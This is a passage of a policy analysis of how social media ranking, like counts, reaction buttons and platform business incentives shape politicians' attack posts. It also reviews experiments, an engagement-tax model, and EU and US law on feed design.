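Software that scores hostility will sometimes demote posts that deserve to be seen. It may take sarcasm literally or treat a victim's anger as abuse. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues note that members of minority groups say that when they describe racism and quote the insults they have received, platforms mistake their posts for hate speech.

Stray and colleagues ran into similar problems. They dropped measures of profanity and flirtation because these flagged too many constructive posts, and a measure of nuance because it mostly tracked length. The Challenging Stereotypes ranking excluded posts that seemed sarcastic, which would be unfair to politicians who use dry humour.

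Even fairly accurate software makes many mistakes when most posts are harmless. Suppose 100 of 1,000 posts are hostile, and the software catches 90 of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the other 900. It then demotes 135 posts, and a third of them (45) are not hostile.

Defenders of these systems can point out that the language model Piccardi and colleagues used agreed with human judges about as well as trained judges agreed with one another. This is reassuring about careless errors, but software that agrees with its human judges will also reproduce their prejudices about whose anger is justified.

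A ranking doesn't have to judge posts by tone alone. The system tested on X counts a polite argument for ignoring an election result toward its hostility score, but may not count a furious complaint about a hospital closure. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge relied more on tone, but gave moral outrage little weight. The highest possible outrage score lowers a post's total by only 0.06. But outraged posts usually scored high on scapegoating and alienation too, and the three together can lower the total by 0.17.

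### Challengers and protest movements

Demoting divisive posts could also favour politicians already in office. A mayor can post about new roads and school repairs, while a challenger has to explain what the mayor has done wrong. Protesters face a similar problem if they need to anger people about an injustice the other side would prefer to ignore. Under bridging-based ranking, a demand for an inquiry into police violence would rank low if one party's supporters rated it poorly, even if the complaint was true.

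The choice of sources can add to this advantage. Diverse Approval took its replacement posts from a list that included news organisations, civil society groups, state governors and national legislators. Sitting politicians could therefore qualify through their office, but a candidate running against one would have had to qualify some other way.

Responding to concerns about censorship, Chenyan Jia, a co-author of the X study, told Northeastern University, "We didn't remove anything." Readers could still find the hostile posts if they scrolled far enough. But exposure to those posts fell by 91%, so for a politician who needs an audience, demoting a post has nearly the same effect as removing it.

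The high cut-off offers better protection. A post had to express at least four of the eight attitudes to be demoted, so ordinary criticism of a mayor would usually keep its place. The study in *Science* also found no sign that the effect on readers' feelings differed between the parties. That doesn't show the system treated politicians equally, since one party's posts could have crossed the cut-off more often. Checking this would require a platform to publish how often it demotes posts by each party, and by incumbents and challengers.

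### Bland posts and new ways to game the score

Politicians may also find that the easiest way to please both sides is to avoid politics. If Democrats and Republicans would both rate a photo of a senator's cat a 4, it would outrank the progress report. Ovadya and Thorburn acknowledge this danger, using cat memes as their example. They suggest combining bridging with other signals that reward more substantial posts.

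Diverse Approval partly solved the problem by replacing political posts only with other political posts, so nonpolitical posts could not displace them. But vague statements about unity could still rank highly, and a platform that used bridging for every political post might hide disagreements that voters need to know about before an election. Ovadya and Thorburn leave open the question of when bridging is appropriate.

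They also ask what "bridging-bait" would look like. Politicians could attack a group that both parties' voters dislike, such as an unpopular foreign country or a small minority, and get high ratings from both sides. Under the formula that rewards constructive qualities, they could raise an attack's score by adding a personal story. A full score for the story adds 0.17 to the total, while a full score for insult subtracts 0.13. The story would not fully offset a crude insult, because the software would probably also score the insult as toxic and subtract another 0.13, but it might offset a milder one.

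Every ranking invites some manipulation, and politicians already write posts to provoke replies. The tactics that bridging would encourage could do less harm than these or more. A politician who adds a personal story to an attack may at least tell voters something, but one who turns both parties against a minority could do more damage than ordinary partisan insults. A platform that adopted bridging would therefore still need to watch for attacks on groups outside the two parties.

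### If a whole platform changed its ranking

Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform changes everyone's ranking. Less polarized users might share fewer polarizing posts with one another, and journalists and politicians would have a new reason to write constructively. Their experiment could not test this because, like others of its kind, it changed only volunteers' feeds.

The invented office that learns from its likes shows how such a change might work. When each attack earns 60 extra likes, attacks eventually make up 31% of its posts. If a new ranking cuts the bonus to 20 likes, the share settles at about 23%, even though no one in the office has decided to be more civil.

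Real politicians may respond much less than this. Spanish politicians changed their topics only slightly when feedback changed, and no researcher has measured how much a new ranking would change politicians' tone. The response could be larger if rival parties toned down their posts at the same time.

A platform could test whether ranking affects how politicians post by changing it for everyone in some countries and comparing politicians' posts there with those elsewhere. Facebook's 2021 tests instead began with only some of the users in each country.

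## Hiding or changing likes, counts and reaction buttons

A platform could also keep its ranking and change the feedback politicians see. If likes are a poor guide to public approval and politicians learn from them, hiding or replacing them might lead to fewer attack posts. But "hiding likes" can mean four changes, and most of them barely affect the feedback politicians get on their own posts.

| Change | What a politician's office loses | What it keeps |
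|---|---|---|
| Hiding counts from readers | A public show of popularity for journalists, donors and rivals | Its own view of the counts, replies, analytics and follower total |
| Hiding counts from the author | The quickest way to compare one post with another | Replies, follower growth, press coverage, and analytics unless the platform hides those too |
| Hiding who liked a post | Public proof of who its supporters are, and the names themselves if the platform hides them from authors | The counts and everything else |
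| Removing likes from the ranking's inputs | The extra reach that predicted likes bring | All the visible counts |

Hiding counts from a post's author is the only one of these changes that directly weakens the feedback from which a politician's office might learn to attack, but it is hard to do thoroughly. If readers can still see the counts, staff can check them from another account. If the platform hides the counts from everyone, staff may still notice that an attack brought new followers or a mention on cable news, though the office would probably learn less from those slower signals than from likes.

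Hiding only likes could make attacks look more successful to politicians' staff, who might judge posts by comments instead. Kistner and colleagues found that attacks by members of Congress on Facebook drew 21% more likes than the member's average post and 93% more comments.

Removing likes from the ranking could backfire for the same reason. In the invented example with a reply weight of 15, the attack post scores 0.42 and the progress report 0.10. Without likes, they score 0.36 and 0.05, so the attack post's score goes from about four times the progress report's to about seven times. To reduce the reward for attacks, a platform would have to give less weight to replies and shares as well.

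### Instagram's hidden counts

Instagram began hiding like counts from readers in Canada in May 2019 and extended the test to six more countries that July (Ortutay, 2019, *Instagram Is Testing a Change That Could Benefit Your Mental Health*). The aim was to relieve social pressure, especially on young people. People could still see the totals on their own posts (Platformer, *What Instagram really learned from hiding like counts*), so a politician in the test would still have known how many likes each post received.

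The company had not published its results by April 2021, as Social Media Today noted, but the documents that Frances Haugen copied describe them. *Democracy and Internet Governance Initiative (DIGI)*, a working paper from Harvard's Shorenstein Center, summarises these documents. Hiding the counts reduced Instagram's revenue by about 1% (±0.9 points) and ad clicks by about 0.9%. Engagement also fell. Users cared less about likes, but found it harder to spot popular posts.

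In a smaller Facebook test in Australia, teenagers worried less about being judged, but older users were no less concerned about receiving likes. Politicians would probably react more like the older users, although few of those users have staff whose work is judged by engagement.

One person in Instagram's tests was pleased that nobody else would notice when a post flopped. A politician would gain the same privacy, and might be more willing to risk a thoughtful post if rivals could not mock its low count. But the politician's staff would still know that it had flopped.

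Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told reporters in May 2021 that hiding like counts had changed people's feelings and use of the app less than expected. Instagram left the counts visible by default and let users hide them. According to Bloomberg News' *Instagram will let users hide likes. Follower counts are staying*, users can hide the count on their own post from others or from themselves, or hide the counts on everyone else's posts. A politician can choose not to see likes, but few offices that judge their work by engagement are likely to do so. Platformer also pointed out that most people keep an app's default settings.

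The artist Ben Grosser, who makes browser tools that remove such numbers, dismissed the episode in *Why Instagram's Like Hiding Saga is a PR Stunt*. The internal documents partly support this view, since they show the company hoped to improve its "reputation and positioning". But the company also ran extensive tests, and its researchers called the decision to launch "a judgment call".

Another internal document suggested capping the reaction counts on other people's posts, according to the Indian news site The Wire. With a cap of 1,000, a post with 1,000 likes and one with 3,600 would both show "1,000+". Readers could still see that a post was popular. To affect politicians' incentives, the platform would also have to cap the counts they see on their own posts.

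Some younger users may soon have no choice about whether like counts are hidden. Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, reported that Meta agreed in August 2026 to change its products to settle a child-safety dispute with 47 state attorneys general and others. The changes include an end to like counts for teenagers, according to Baller Alert's *Meta Settlement Ends Teen-Like Counts And Beauty Filters*, but adult politicians would keep theirs.

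### Whether readers notice the numbers

Counts could also influence readers' opinions by making a view look popular. Researchers tested this in July 2020 with 1,384 people in Ireland, Italy and the United States. Each participant read six tweets by strangers about the COVID-19 pandemic, three that put public health first and three that put the economy first. Some participants saw many likes and retweets on the health tweets, others saw many on the economy tweets, and a control group saw low numbers on all six. Everyone then gave their views on measures such as banning gatherings and closing borders.

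The numbers had no overall effect on these views. When the researchers asked which side's tweets had received more likes, only 34% of participants answered correctly, and some of those may have guessed.

People who spent at least an hour a day on Facebook or Twitter did move toward the more popular side, by about 0.12 standard deviations. The shift was concentrated among those who also answered the question about likes correctly, roughly a tenth of all participants. This suggests that counts influence the few people who notice them, but the evidence is mixed. When the researchers prompted a separate group of Americans to pay attention to likes before reading the tweets, the effect among heavy users disappeared. If attention were the cause, the prompt should have strengthened the effect.

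The lack of an overall effect on readers is weak evidence about how counts affect the people who write posts. Readers only glance at the counts on strangers' posts, while a politician's staff see the counts on their own posts every day, can compare posts, and may have to report the results to their employer. The experiment also measured opinions about the pandemic, not whether counts change what politicians write next.

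Readers' habits could still affect authors indirectly. One of Instagram's testers would normally scroll past a meme, but might read it if it had 100,000 likes. If many people behave this way, visible counts help popular posts become more popular, and hiding them might shrink an attack post's relative lead over a progress report. An equal percentage fall in likes across all posts would leave that lead unchanged. If every post lost 2% of its likes, an attack post with 3,600 would drop to 3,528 and a progress report with 1,000 would drop to 980, so the attack post would still have 3.6 times as many.

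### X's private likes

On 12 June 2024, X stopped showing the public who had liked a post. Authors could still see who had liked their posts, the counts stayed visible, and likes carried the same weight in the ranking, so the change took almost nothing away from a politician's office. It could even have encouraged attacks, if people who had been embarrassed to like an insult publicly began to do so privately.

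In *Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content*, Chuai, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested whether engagement with such content rose after liker identities were hidden. They collected 153,704 posts by 1,045 accounts from eight weeks before the change to four weeks after it. They classed accounts as "risky" if people might not want others to see them endorsing those accounts. This group included 562 politicians, as well as political influencers, extremists and sex workers. The comparison group was made up of actors, singers, gamers and technology influencers.

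Likes on the risky accounts' posts rose by about 1% relative to likes on the others, and fell by about 1% relative to reposts of the same posts, which had stayed public. Neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero. The researchers considered changes of less than 1% too small to matter and concluded there was truly no effect. That conclusion is a little too confident, because the plausible range for the first comparison runs from a fall of 2.3% to a rise of 4.4%.

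The average could also hide a larger effect on attack posts, because the researchers classified whole accounts rather than individual posts, so a senator's photo of a new bridge counted as just as risky as an insult. Suppose a fifth of politicians' posts are attacks, and these get 60% more likes than the average post. If private liking raised likes on attacks by 10%, politicians' total likes would rise by only about 3%, which the researchers could easily have missed. However, accounts that had posted more negatively before the change showed no clear increase either.

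In a separate survey of 203 American users, participants said they would be slightly more willing to like posts on controversial subjects if nobody else could see their likes. For posts about immigration, average willingness rose from 38.6 to 43.7 on a scale from 0 to 100. But people do not always act on such intentions, and nearly half the participants first heard of X's change from the survey. Ignorance of the change probably does not explain the lack of effect, though, since the result was similar when the researchers looked at likes four months later.

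The like totals show no sign that private likes drew in large numbers of people who rarely react to politicians, which could have made the counts more representative. Chuai and colleagues had no data on individual users, so they could not tell whether different people were now doing the liking.

### Trust and distrust buttons

A platform could offer different reaction buttons instead of hiding reactions. In *Changing the incentive structure of social media platforms*, Globig, Holtz and colleagues (2023) tested "trust" and "distrust" buttons intended to reward people for sharing accurate information. They ran six experiments with 951 participants on a simulated platform.

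In the first experiment, 106 Democrats and Republicans reacted to 100 news posts, half of them false. They clicked "distrust" on false posts more often than on true ones, by 15.6 percentage points. The difference for "dislike" was only 3.4 points. The difference between true and false posts was also larger for "trust" (9.9 points) than for "like" (6.0 points).

New participants then chose which posts to share. After each share, they saw how many people had supposedly just reacted to it, although the numbers really came from the first experiment. The table shows how much more often they shared true posts than false ones, in percentage points:

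| Feedback | One kind of reaction shown (288 people) | Positive and negative reactions shown (391 people) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 | 0.8 |
| Likes or dislikes | 8.5 | 4.2 |
| Trust or distrust | 18.0 | 10.1 |

Sharers who received trust or distrust feedback were more careful about accuracy. In the larger experiment they also shared more posts than those who received likes and dislikes, but the smaller one found no clear difference. Unlike the COVID-19 experiment, this one tested how counts affect the people who receive them. Its results suggest that changing the kind of reactions people receive can change what they post. Part of the effect may have come from the word "trust" reminding people to think about accuracy. Participants also shared ready-made posts, whereas politicians write their own and their careers depend on them.

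Partisan loyalty is the main threat to trust buttons. Democrats used them more accurately than Republicans, though both groups used them more accurately than likes and dislikes. For the experiment that showed positive and negative reactions together, Globig and colleagues chose 40 posts that both parties had trusted about equally. But trust feedback also worked in the experiments that used all 100 posts, so its success did not depend on leaving out partisan posts.

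An audience that mostly supports the author would be a harder test. The first experiment had almost equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, but most of a politician's followers are from one side. Suppose 30% of supporters and 20% of opponents click "trust" on an accurate progress report, while 40% of supporters and 2% of opponents click it on a misleading attack.

| 1,000 readers | Trust clicks, progress report | Trust clicks, misleading attack |
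|---|---|---|
| 500 supporters, 500 opponents | 250 | 210 |
| 900 supporters, 100 opponents | 290 | 362 |

The evenly split audience rewards the accurate report, but the politician's own followers reward the attack. On a real platform, opponents could also click "distrust" on everything a politician posts, which participants in the experiments had little reason to do. A simple count of trust clicks would therefore probably become another measure of loyalty.

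A platform could reduce this problem by giving each side equal weight, much as Community Notes requires agreement between raters with different viewpoints. In the example, the progress report would score 25% and the attack 21%, whatever the mix of followers. The platform would first have to work out which side each reader was on.

Even if such buttons worked as intended, they would discourage false attacks more than rude ones. A politician who correctly says that an opponent voted to close a hospital, and then calls the opponent a coward, might still earn many people's trust. A button for rating whether a post was fair or respectful would address tone more directly. Globig and colleagues did not test such a button, and partisans might disagree about fairness even more than about facts.

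### How to test hidden counts on politicians

None of these researchers tested whether politicians post differently when a platform hides or changes the response to their posts that they see. Chuai and colleagues included politicians, but measured the likes the politicians received, not what they wrote.

Testing whether seeing counts affects what politicians post would be easier than testing a new ranking, because a platform can hide counts from one politician and leave them visible to another. It could hide the public counts on all participating politicians' posts, let half of the offices see their totals privately, and compare what the two groups write. It would also have to remove the figures from the other offices' notifications and analytics. Readers would see no counts on either group's posts, so any difference in the writing would come from whether the offices could see their totals.

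Hiding like counts might not change experienced politicians' posts much, because their offices would still remember what earned likes before. The invented office that has learned to expect 60 extra likes from each attack devotes 31% of its posts to attacks. If it stopped seeing likes, it would have no new results to correct that estimate, so it would carry on as before. Newly elected politicians would be better subjects, provided they had not hired staff who learned elsewhere to post attacks for likes.

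## Business incentives, user choice and law

Platforms could adopt most of these redesigns now, but they have a financial reason not to. They sell advertising, so they earn more when people stay longer and see or click on more ads, as ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) explains. If attack posts keep people engaged, a platform that stops promoting them may lose money. If platforms don't make these changes voluntarily, users would have to choose different feeds or governments would have to require them.

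### What toxic content earns a platform

The best estimate of the cost comes from an experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), reported in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*. They recruited 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube to install a browser extension. For two weeks the extension only recorded what people saw and did. It then began hiding toxic posts, comments and replies from a randomly chosen group, without telling them when it started. It hid any text that software scored above 0.3, a score meaning that about three people in ten would probably call the text toxic. Over six weeks this removed 7% of the content the group would have seen and cut the average toxicity of what remained in their feeds and comment sections by 73% compared with the control group's.

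| Outcome | Effect of hiding toxic content |
|---|---|
| Combined index of engagement | −0.054 SD |
| Time on Facebook | −1.3 minutes a day (9%) |
| Ads seen on Facebook | −2.3 a day (27%) |
| Ads seen on Twitter | −0.5 a day (6%) |
| Time on 38 other websites | +1.8 minutes a day (22%) |
| Toxicity of users' own posts and comments, Facebook | −30% |
| Toxicity of users' own posts and comments, Twitter | −25% |

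The abstract that Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues revised in May 2026 reports the same pattern, without figures.

At the 2022 American price of $6.72 per thousand ads, showing a user 2.3 fewer ads a day cost Facebook about 1.5 cents a day. For 100 million such users, that would come to more than $500 million a year. To make up for showing 27% fewer ads, Facebook would have to charge about 37% more for each one. Advertisers might pay extra to keep their brands away from insults, but the researchers doubted that they would pay enough. When Musk's takeover of Twitter alarmed advertisers, its average price fell from $1.75 per thousand ads in 2022 to $0.68 in 2023, but by 2024 it had recovered to $2.23.

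The participants were heavy desktop users, so these losses may not apply to everyone. Hiding posts is also more drastic than moving them down, and experiments with milder changes to the ranking had smaller or mixed effects on time spent.

The extra time on other websites went mainly to other social media, such as Reddit. A platform that acts alone may therefore lose users to competitors. A law would remove this disadvantage only if it covered every platform. Rizzi and Stalinski (2025) warn in *Toxic Content and Engagement* that regulation pushes users toward less regulated spaces.

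The fall in the toxicity of users' own posts is unusually good evidence that changing what people see can change what they write. Part of the fall may have happened simply because someone who never sees an insult cannot reply to it in kind. Politicians' offices are less likely than ordinary users to write in the heat of an argument. Few of their posts would cross such a toxicity threshold, and a politely worded attack would lose no reach. Motte, using different software and a slightly lower cut-off, classed fewer than one in twenty tweets by members of Congress as toxic.

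People may click on hateful posts out of curiosity and still prefer not to see them, which would weaken a platform's defense that people want toxic content. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that those shown more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments. But there were signs that people wanted more money to read further posts like a hateful one than to read posts like a similar neutral one. The researchers found no such difference for a post that merely contained swearing.

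In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) conclude that curbing toxic content can harm users psychologically, and they value the harm at about $158 per participant. They suggest that people may have felt lonelier, or less morally superior to others. A platform could therefore argue that leaving toxic content up sometimes serves both its commercial interest and its users' well-being.

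### How weight on likes can favour extremes

Economists have modelled why a profit-seeking platform might choose a ranking that divides its users. Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, in *Ranking for engagement*, published in the *Journal of Public Economics* in 2026, use the ranking rule that D'Ignazi and colleagues tested on their small news site. A click adds 1 to an article's popularity, and a like or share adds a further η. The model works as follows:

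1. There is a true answer to some question, such as how well a candidate would govern. Readers' beliefs and the claims in news articles are both scattered around it in a bell curve, so most are close to the truth.
2. Readers can see which side an article is on before they click. Most prefer their own side, and all are more likely to click on articles near the top.
3. After clicking, readers like or share an article only if it is close to their own view. Readers with extreme views do so more often.
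4. The platform puts the most popular articles at the top for the next reader.

With one simplifying assumption, that an article's average rank falls in a straight line as its expected popularity rises, the clicks on articles at position *y* are roughly proportional to:

(1 + η × likes and shares per click at *y*) × number of articles at *y*

If η is zero, clicks follow the supply of articles and cluster around the truth. As η grows, clicks increasingly follow likes, which come disproportionately from the extremes. In the researchers' simulations, raising η from 0 to 100 increased polarization, the distance between what the two sides read, from 1.8 to 2.8. Misinformation, the average distance between what people read and the truth, rose from 2.4 to 3.6. Engagement also rose, because readers saw more of the articles that attract likes.

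The result depends mainly on step 3. If moderates were as likely as extremists to like and share articles, most likes and shares would come from moderates, and giving likes more weight would move articles close to the truth up the ranking. Engagement would still rise, but polarization and misinformation would fall. Germano and colleagues cite a study of over 10 million American Facebook users in which people with strong views did a large part of the sharing of political news, but not of sports or entertainment.

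The evidence from politics therefore supports the direction of that assumption well, but its strength is less certain. In the model's formula, a reader exactly at the centre never likes anything, whereas D'Ignazi and colleagues found a smaller gap between moderates and strong partisans, which would produce a much weaker effect.

The model also places the truth about midway between the two sides, so any article far from the centre counts as misinformation. If one side were largely right about a question, distance from the centre would no longer indicate misinformation, and Germano and colleagues acknowledge that the results might change. The model does not include politicians, and its supply of articles is fixed. It therefore explains why a platform might show people more extreme content but does not address whether anyone would write more of it.

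Germano and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in surveys from before and after Facebook's 2018 overhaul, which gave more weight to shares and reactions. In Italy and the United States, people who relied on the internet, and Facebook in particular, for political information became more likely to hold extreme positions than people who did not. They also became more affectively polarized. Unlike the Meta experiments, this comparison covers a change to everyone's feed. But Facebook users differ from other people in many ways, and Italy held a general election in March 2018, two months after Facebook announced the overhaul. The campaign may have affected people who followed politics online more than those who did not.

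### A tax on likes and shares

Germano and colleagues propose an "engagement tax", which the platform would pay on every like or share. The platform would then choose the η that gives the highest value of:

engagement − tax rate × number of likes and shares

A tax on likes and shares would give the platform a reason to lower η, since a higher η produces more likes and so a bigger tax bill. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, one that makes a company pay for harm it causes to others. A government could collect it without judging which posts are true or divisive, because likes and shares are easy to count and audit.

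The response may be more abrupt than this suggests. In the model, each reader clicks on exactly one article, so the ranking can change the number of likes but not clicks. Suppose 1,000 readers choose among articles, of which 80% are moderate and 20% are extreme. One in ten clicks on moderate articles leads to a like, compared with four in ten on extreme articles. The platform values each click and each like at 1.

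| Weight on a like (η) | Clicks on extreme articles | Likes | Value to platform, no tax | Tax of 0.5 per like | Tax of 1.5 per like |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 160 | 1,160 | 1,080 | **920** |
| 10 | 385 | 215 | 1,215 | 1,108 | 892 |
| 100 | 482 | 245 | **1,245** | **1,122** | 878 |

The highest value in each column is in bold. A tax of 0.5 leaves the platform's choice unchanged, because every extra like still brings in more than it costs. Once the tax exceeds the value of a like, the platform drops the weight on likes to zero. A government that set the tax slightly below that value would therefore collect money without changing the platform's choice. The response would be gradual only if something else, such as advertisers who dislike extreme content, limited how much weight the platform wants to put on likes.

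A real platform could also avoid the tax by ranking on something else. If it ranked on replies instead of likes and shares, attack posts could rank higher. Germano and colleagues suggest higher tax rates for the kinds of engagement most closely linked to polarization. They add that a platform might respond by personalizing its rankings more. In their model, this raises polarization no matter which users like posts, so they say a government might have to regulate personalization as well.

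### Letting readers choose

Readers who dislike engagement-based ranking can sometimes switch to another feed. X has its Following feed, Meta offers chronological feeds, and Bluesky lets people pick feeds that outsiders have built. A reader could in principle choose a bridging feed or one based on selected values. Letting readers choose avoids the question of who should decide what is divisive, because each reader decides.

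How much a chronological feed option changes politicians' incentives depends on how many readers switch to it. Most people keep an app's default settings, as Platformer noted about Instagram's option to hide like counts. In the 2023 experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, about 24% of participants were already using the chronological feed. However, X shows that feed in a tab beside the ranked one, and other platforms may make it harder to find.

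In the earlier example, an attack post reached 60,000 people when everyone used the ranked feed and 20,000 when nobody did, while the progress report reached 20,000 either way. Suppose 24% of the politician's potential audience use a chronological feed. The attack would then reach 50,400 people, about two and a half times as many as the progress report. Even if half the audience switched, it would reach 40,000. The politician's office would have almost as much reason to attack as before, and readers who switched would still see attacks from politicians they followed.

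The people who switch may also be those who least enjoy attacks. If so, the ranking model would learn from the remaining users, who enjoy attacks more, and might promote attacks more strongly to them. Nobody seems to have measured this.

The effect of finer controls within a ranked feed can wear off quickly. Researchers at Northeastern University trained automated TikTok accounts by having each watch more than 200 videos on one subject, such as cooking, fitness or sports betting. Some accounts then pressed "Not interested" on these videos, while others swiped past them. According to PCWPlus' *Pár perc alatt elbukhat a TikTok „Nem érdekel” gombja*, a Hungarian report on the study, the button reduced the unwanted videos, but they could return within minutes once an account stopped pressing it. The researchers did not test political videos. If the button works the same way for those, viewers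 would have to keep pressing it to avoid attack posts, and politicians could soon reach those who stopped.

Changing the default feed would affect far more people than adding an option. A platform could start everyone on a chronological feed and let them choose the ranked one. Users' time on the platform would then fall by most of the amount measured in Meta's experiments, so few companies are likely to do this voluntarily.

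### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act, or DSA, is the main law that deals directly with ranking. Its strictest duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which include Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X.

| Article | What a platform must do |
|---|---|
| 27 | Explain in its terms the main criteria its ranking uses and why some matter more than others, and make any choice of rankings easy to reach |
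| 34 | Assess the risks its service creates, including those from its ranking and those to civic discourse and elections |
| 35 | Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks, which can include changing the ranking |
| 38 | Offer at least one version of each feed that is not based on profiling the reader |

Articles 34, 35 and 38 apply only to the largest platforms. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover.

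A feed without profiling can still rank posts by engagement. A list of the country's most-liked posts, for example, would not use a reader's history but could still favour attacks. In the model by Germano and colleagues, a ranking that is identical for everyone becomes more polarizing as likes are given more weight. The transparency duty could also help politicians' staff see more clearly which reactions to aim for.

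Articles 34 and 35 could do more, because they cover the ranking that most people use. But so far the cases about ranking have mostly concerned health. In February 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) listed personalized recommendations, autoplay and infinite scroll among the app's addictive features. The Commission objected to similar features of Instagram and Facebook in July, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026).

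On 6 November the European Commission objected to TikTok's ranking itself. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes "rabbit holes" in which TikTok keeps showing videos about sadness, isolation or body image to people who have watched similar ones. The Commission said the system treats watching and liking such videos as "positive signs of interest" (Bot Mutiny, *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds*, 2026). TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026).

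*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) points out that repetition can cause harm even if every video follows the rules. This reasoning could extend to political posts. Most attack posts are also legal and within the rules, so any harm from ranking would come from how often people see them. Isola also criticizes TikTok's evidence that it had reduced the risk, because the company counted the rule-breaking videos it had removed, which does not measure how often it repeated permitted ones. To assess political ranking, a regulator would need something closer to the comparison by Milli and colleagues of ranked and chronological feeds for the same people.

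The Commission would also have to show harm to civic discourse, and the evidence on readers' attitudes is mixed. Platforms have given the Commission little help. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* found that the platforms' second set of risk reports, published in November 2025, showed no substantive progress in how platforms dealt with risks to public debate and elections.

The European Commission's case against X, opened in December 2023, is the closest to this subject. The Commission extended the part about ranking in January 2026, according to its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced all the risks of its ranking, including those of switching to a system based on Grok, as SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* explains. The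 Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 over other parts of the case, which concerned deceptive design, advertising transparency and researchers' access to data.

Enforcement has been slow. According to *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, 2026), the November preliminary finding against TikTok was the fifth in that case, and none had yet led to far-reaching consequences for the company.

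### American law and the free-speech objection

The United States has no federal equivalent of the DSA, and the First Amendment limits what legislators could pass. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered laws from Texas and Florida that restricted how platforms could moderate posts. A majority wrote that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards, and that a state may not interfere just to achieve a better balance of views. But the Court sent both cases back to lower courts and expressly did not address feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, without regard to any content standards.

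Engagement-based ranking comes close to that exception. If a company defends its feed as a neutral reflection of what users want, it weakens its claim that the feed is its own speech. But real feeds combine engagement-based ranking with the company's own judgments, since platforms also demote posts that break their rules.

States have had more success with rules for children. California's SB 976 requires parental consent before a platform shows a personalized feed to a minor. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, declined to block the rules on feeds as a whole but blocked a requirement to hide like counts from minors by default. *TikTok faces one-hour default teen feed limit in California after court loss* (Rijo, 2026) reports that TikTok lost the first round of a challenge in November 2026. Even if the law survives, it will barely affect politicians,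 whose audiences are mostly adults. The ruling on like counts suggests that a law hiding them from everyone would be even harder to defend in court.

Opponents of regulation argue that harsh criticism of people in power is the speech a free country most needs to protect. A law that made platforms demote "divisive" posts would let the government decide which criticism people hear. Officials could label an accusation of corruption divisive, and platforms might demote any post that could be considered divisive to avoid fines.

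Supporters reply that the right to speak does not include a right to be promoted. Platforms already decide which posts to promote, and a law could limit how they do so without mentioning any opinion, for example by requiring a chronological option or capping the weight given to replies in ranking. A politician could still publish an attack, and followers could still read it.

This response is convincing for a chronological option, which leaves both the politician and the reader free. It is weaker for compulsory demotion, which can reduce a post's readership nearly as much as removal. A cap on replies falls between the two. It doesn't single out any opinion, but a court might still ask whether legislators chose it to suppress a kind of speech.

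A tax on engagement, such as likes, might face an objection similar to the one against a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. The Supreme Court struck down that tax in 1983 because it singled out the press. The objection would be more likely if the engagement tax applied only to political posts, as Germano and colleagues suggest it could.

### Legislators with accounts of their own

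The politicians who would write these laws also post on the platforms. Some would be voting to weaken a system that rewards their attacks with likes, shares and television coverage.

Most politicians seldom make personal attacks and lose attention to the few who often do, so they might welcome a ranking that rewarded attacks less. But they also benefit from posting ordinary partisan criticism, and none of them can be sure which posts a new ranking would demote.

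Each party may support regulation mainly when it believes the other is gaining from a platform's ranking. If X's ranking favours conservative content, as Gauthier and colleagues found, Republicans have less reason than Democrats to change it. After Facebook's 2018 overhaul, the complaints came from Republican leaders.

Sitting legislators of both parties want to keep their seats, and a rule against divisive posts could protect them from challengers. Requiring platforms to offer a chronological feed would give legislators much less opportunity to favour themselves, but it would also do less to change what politicians write.
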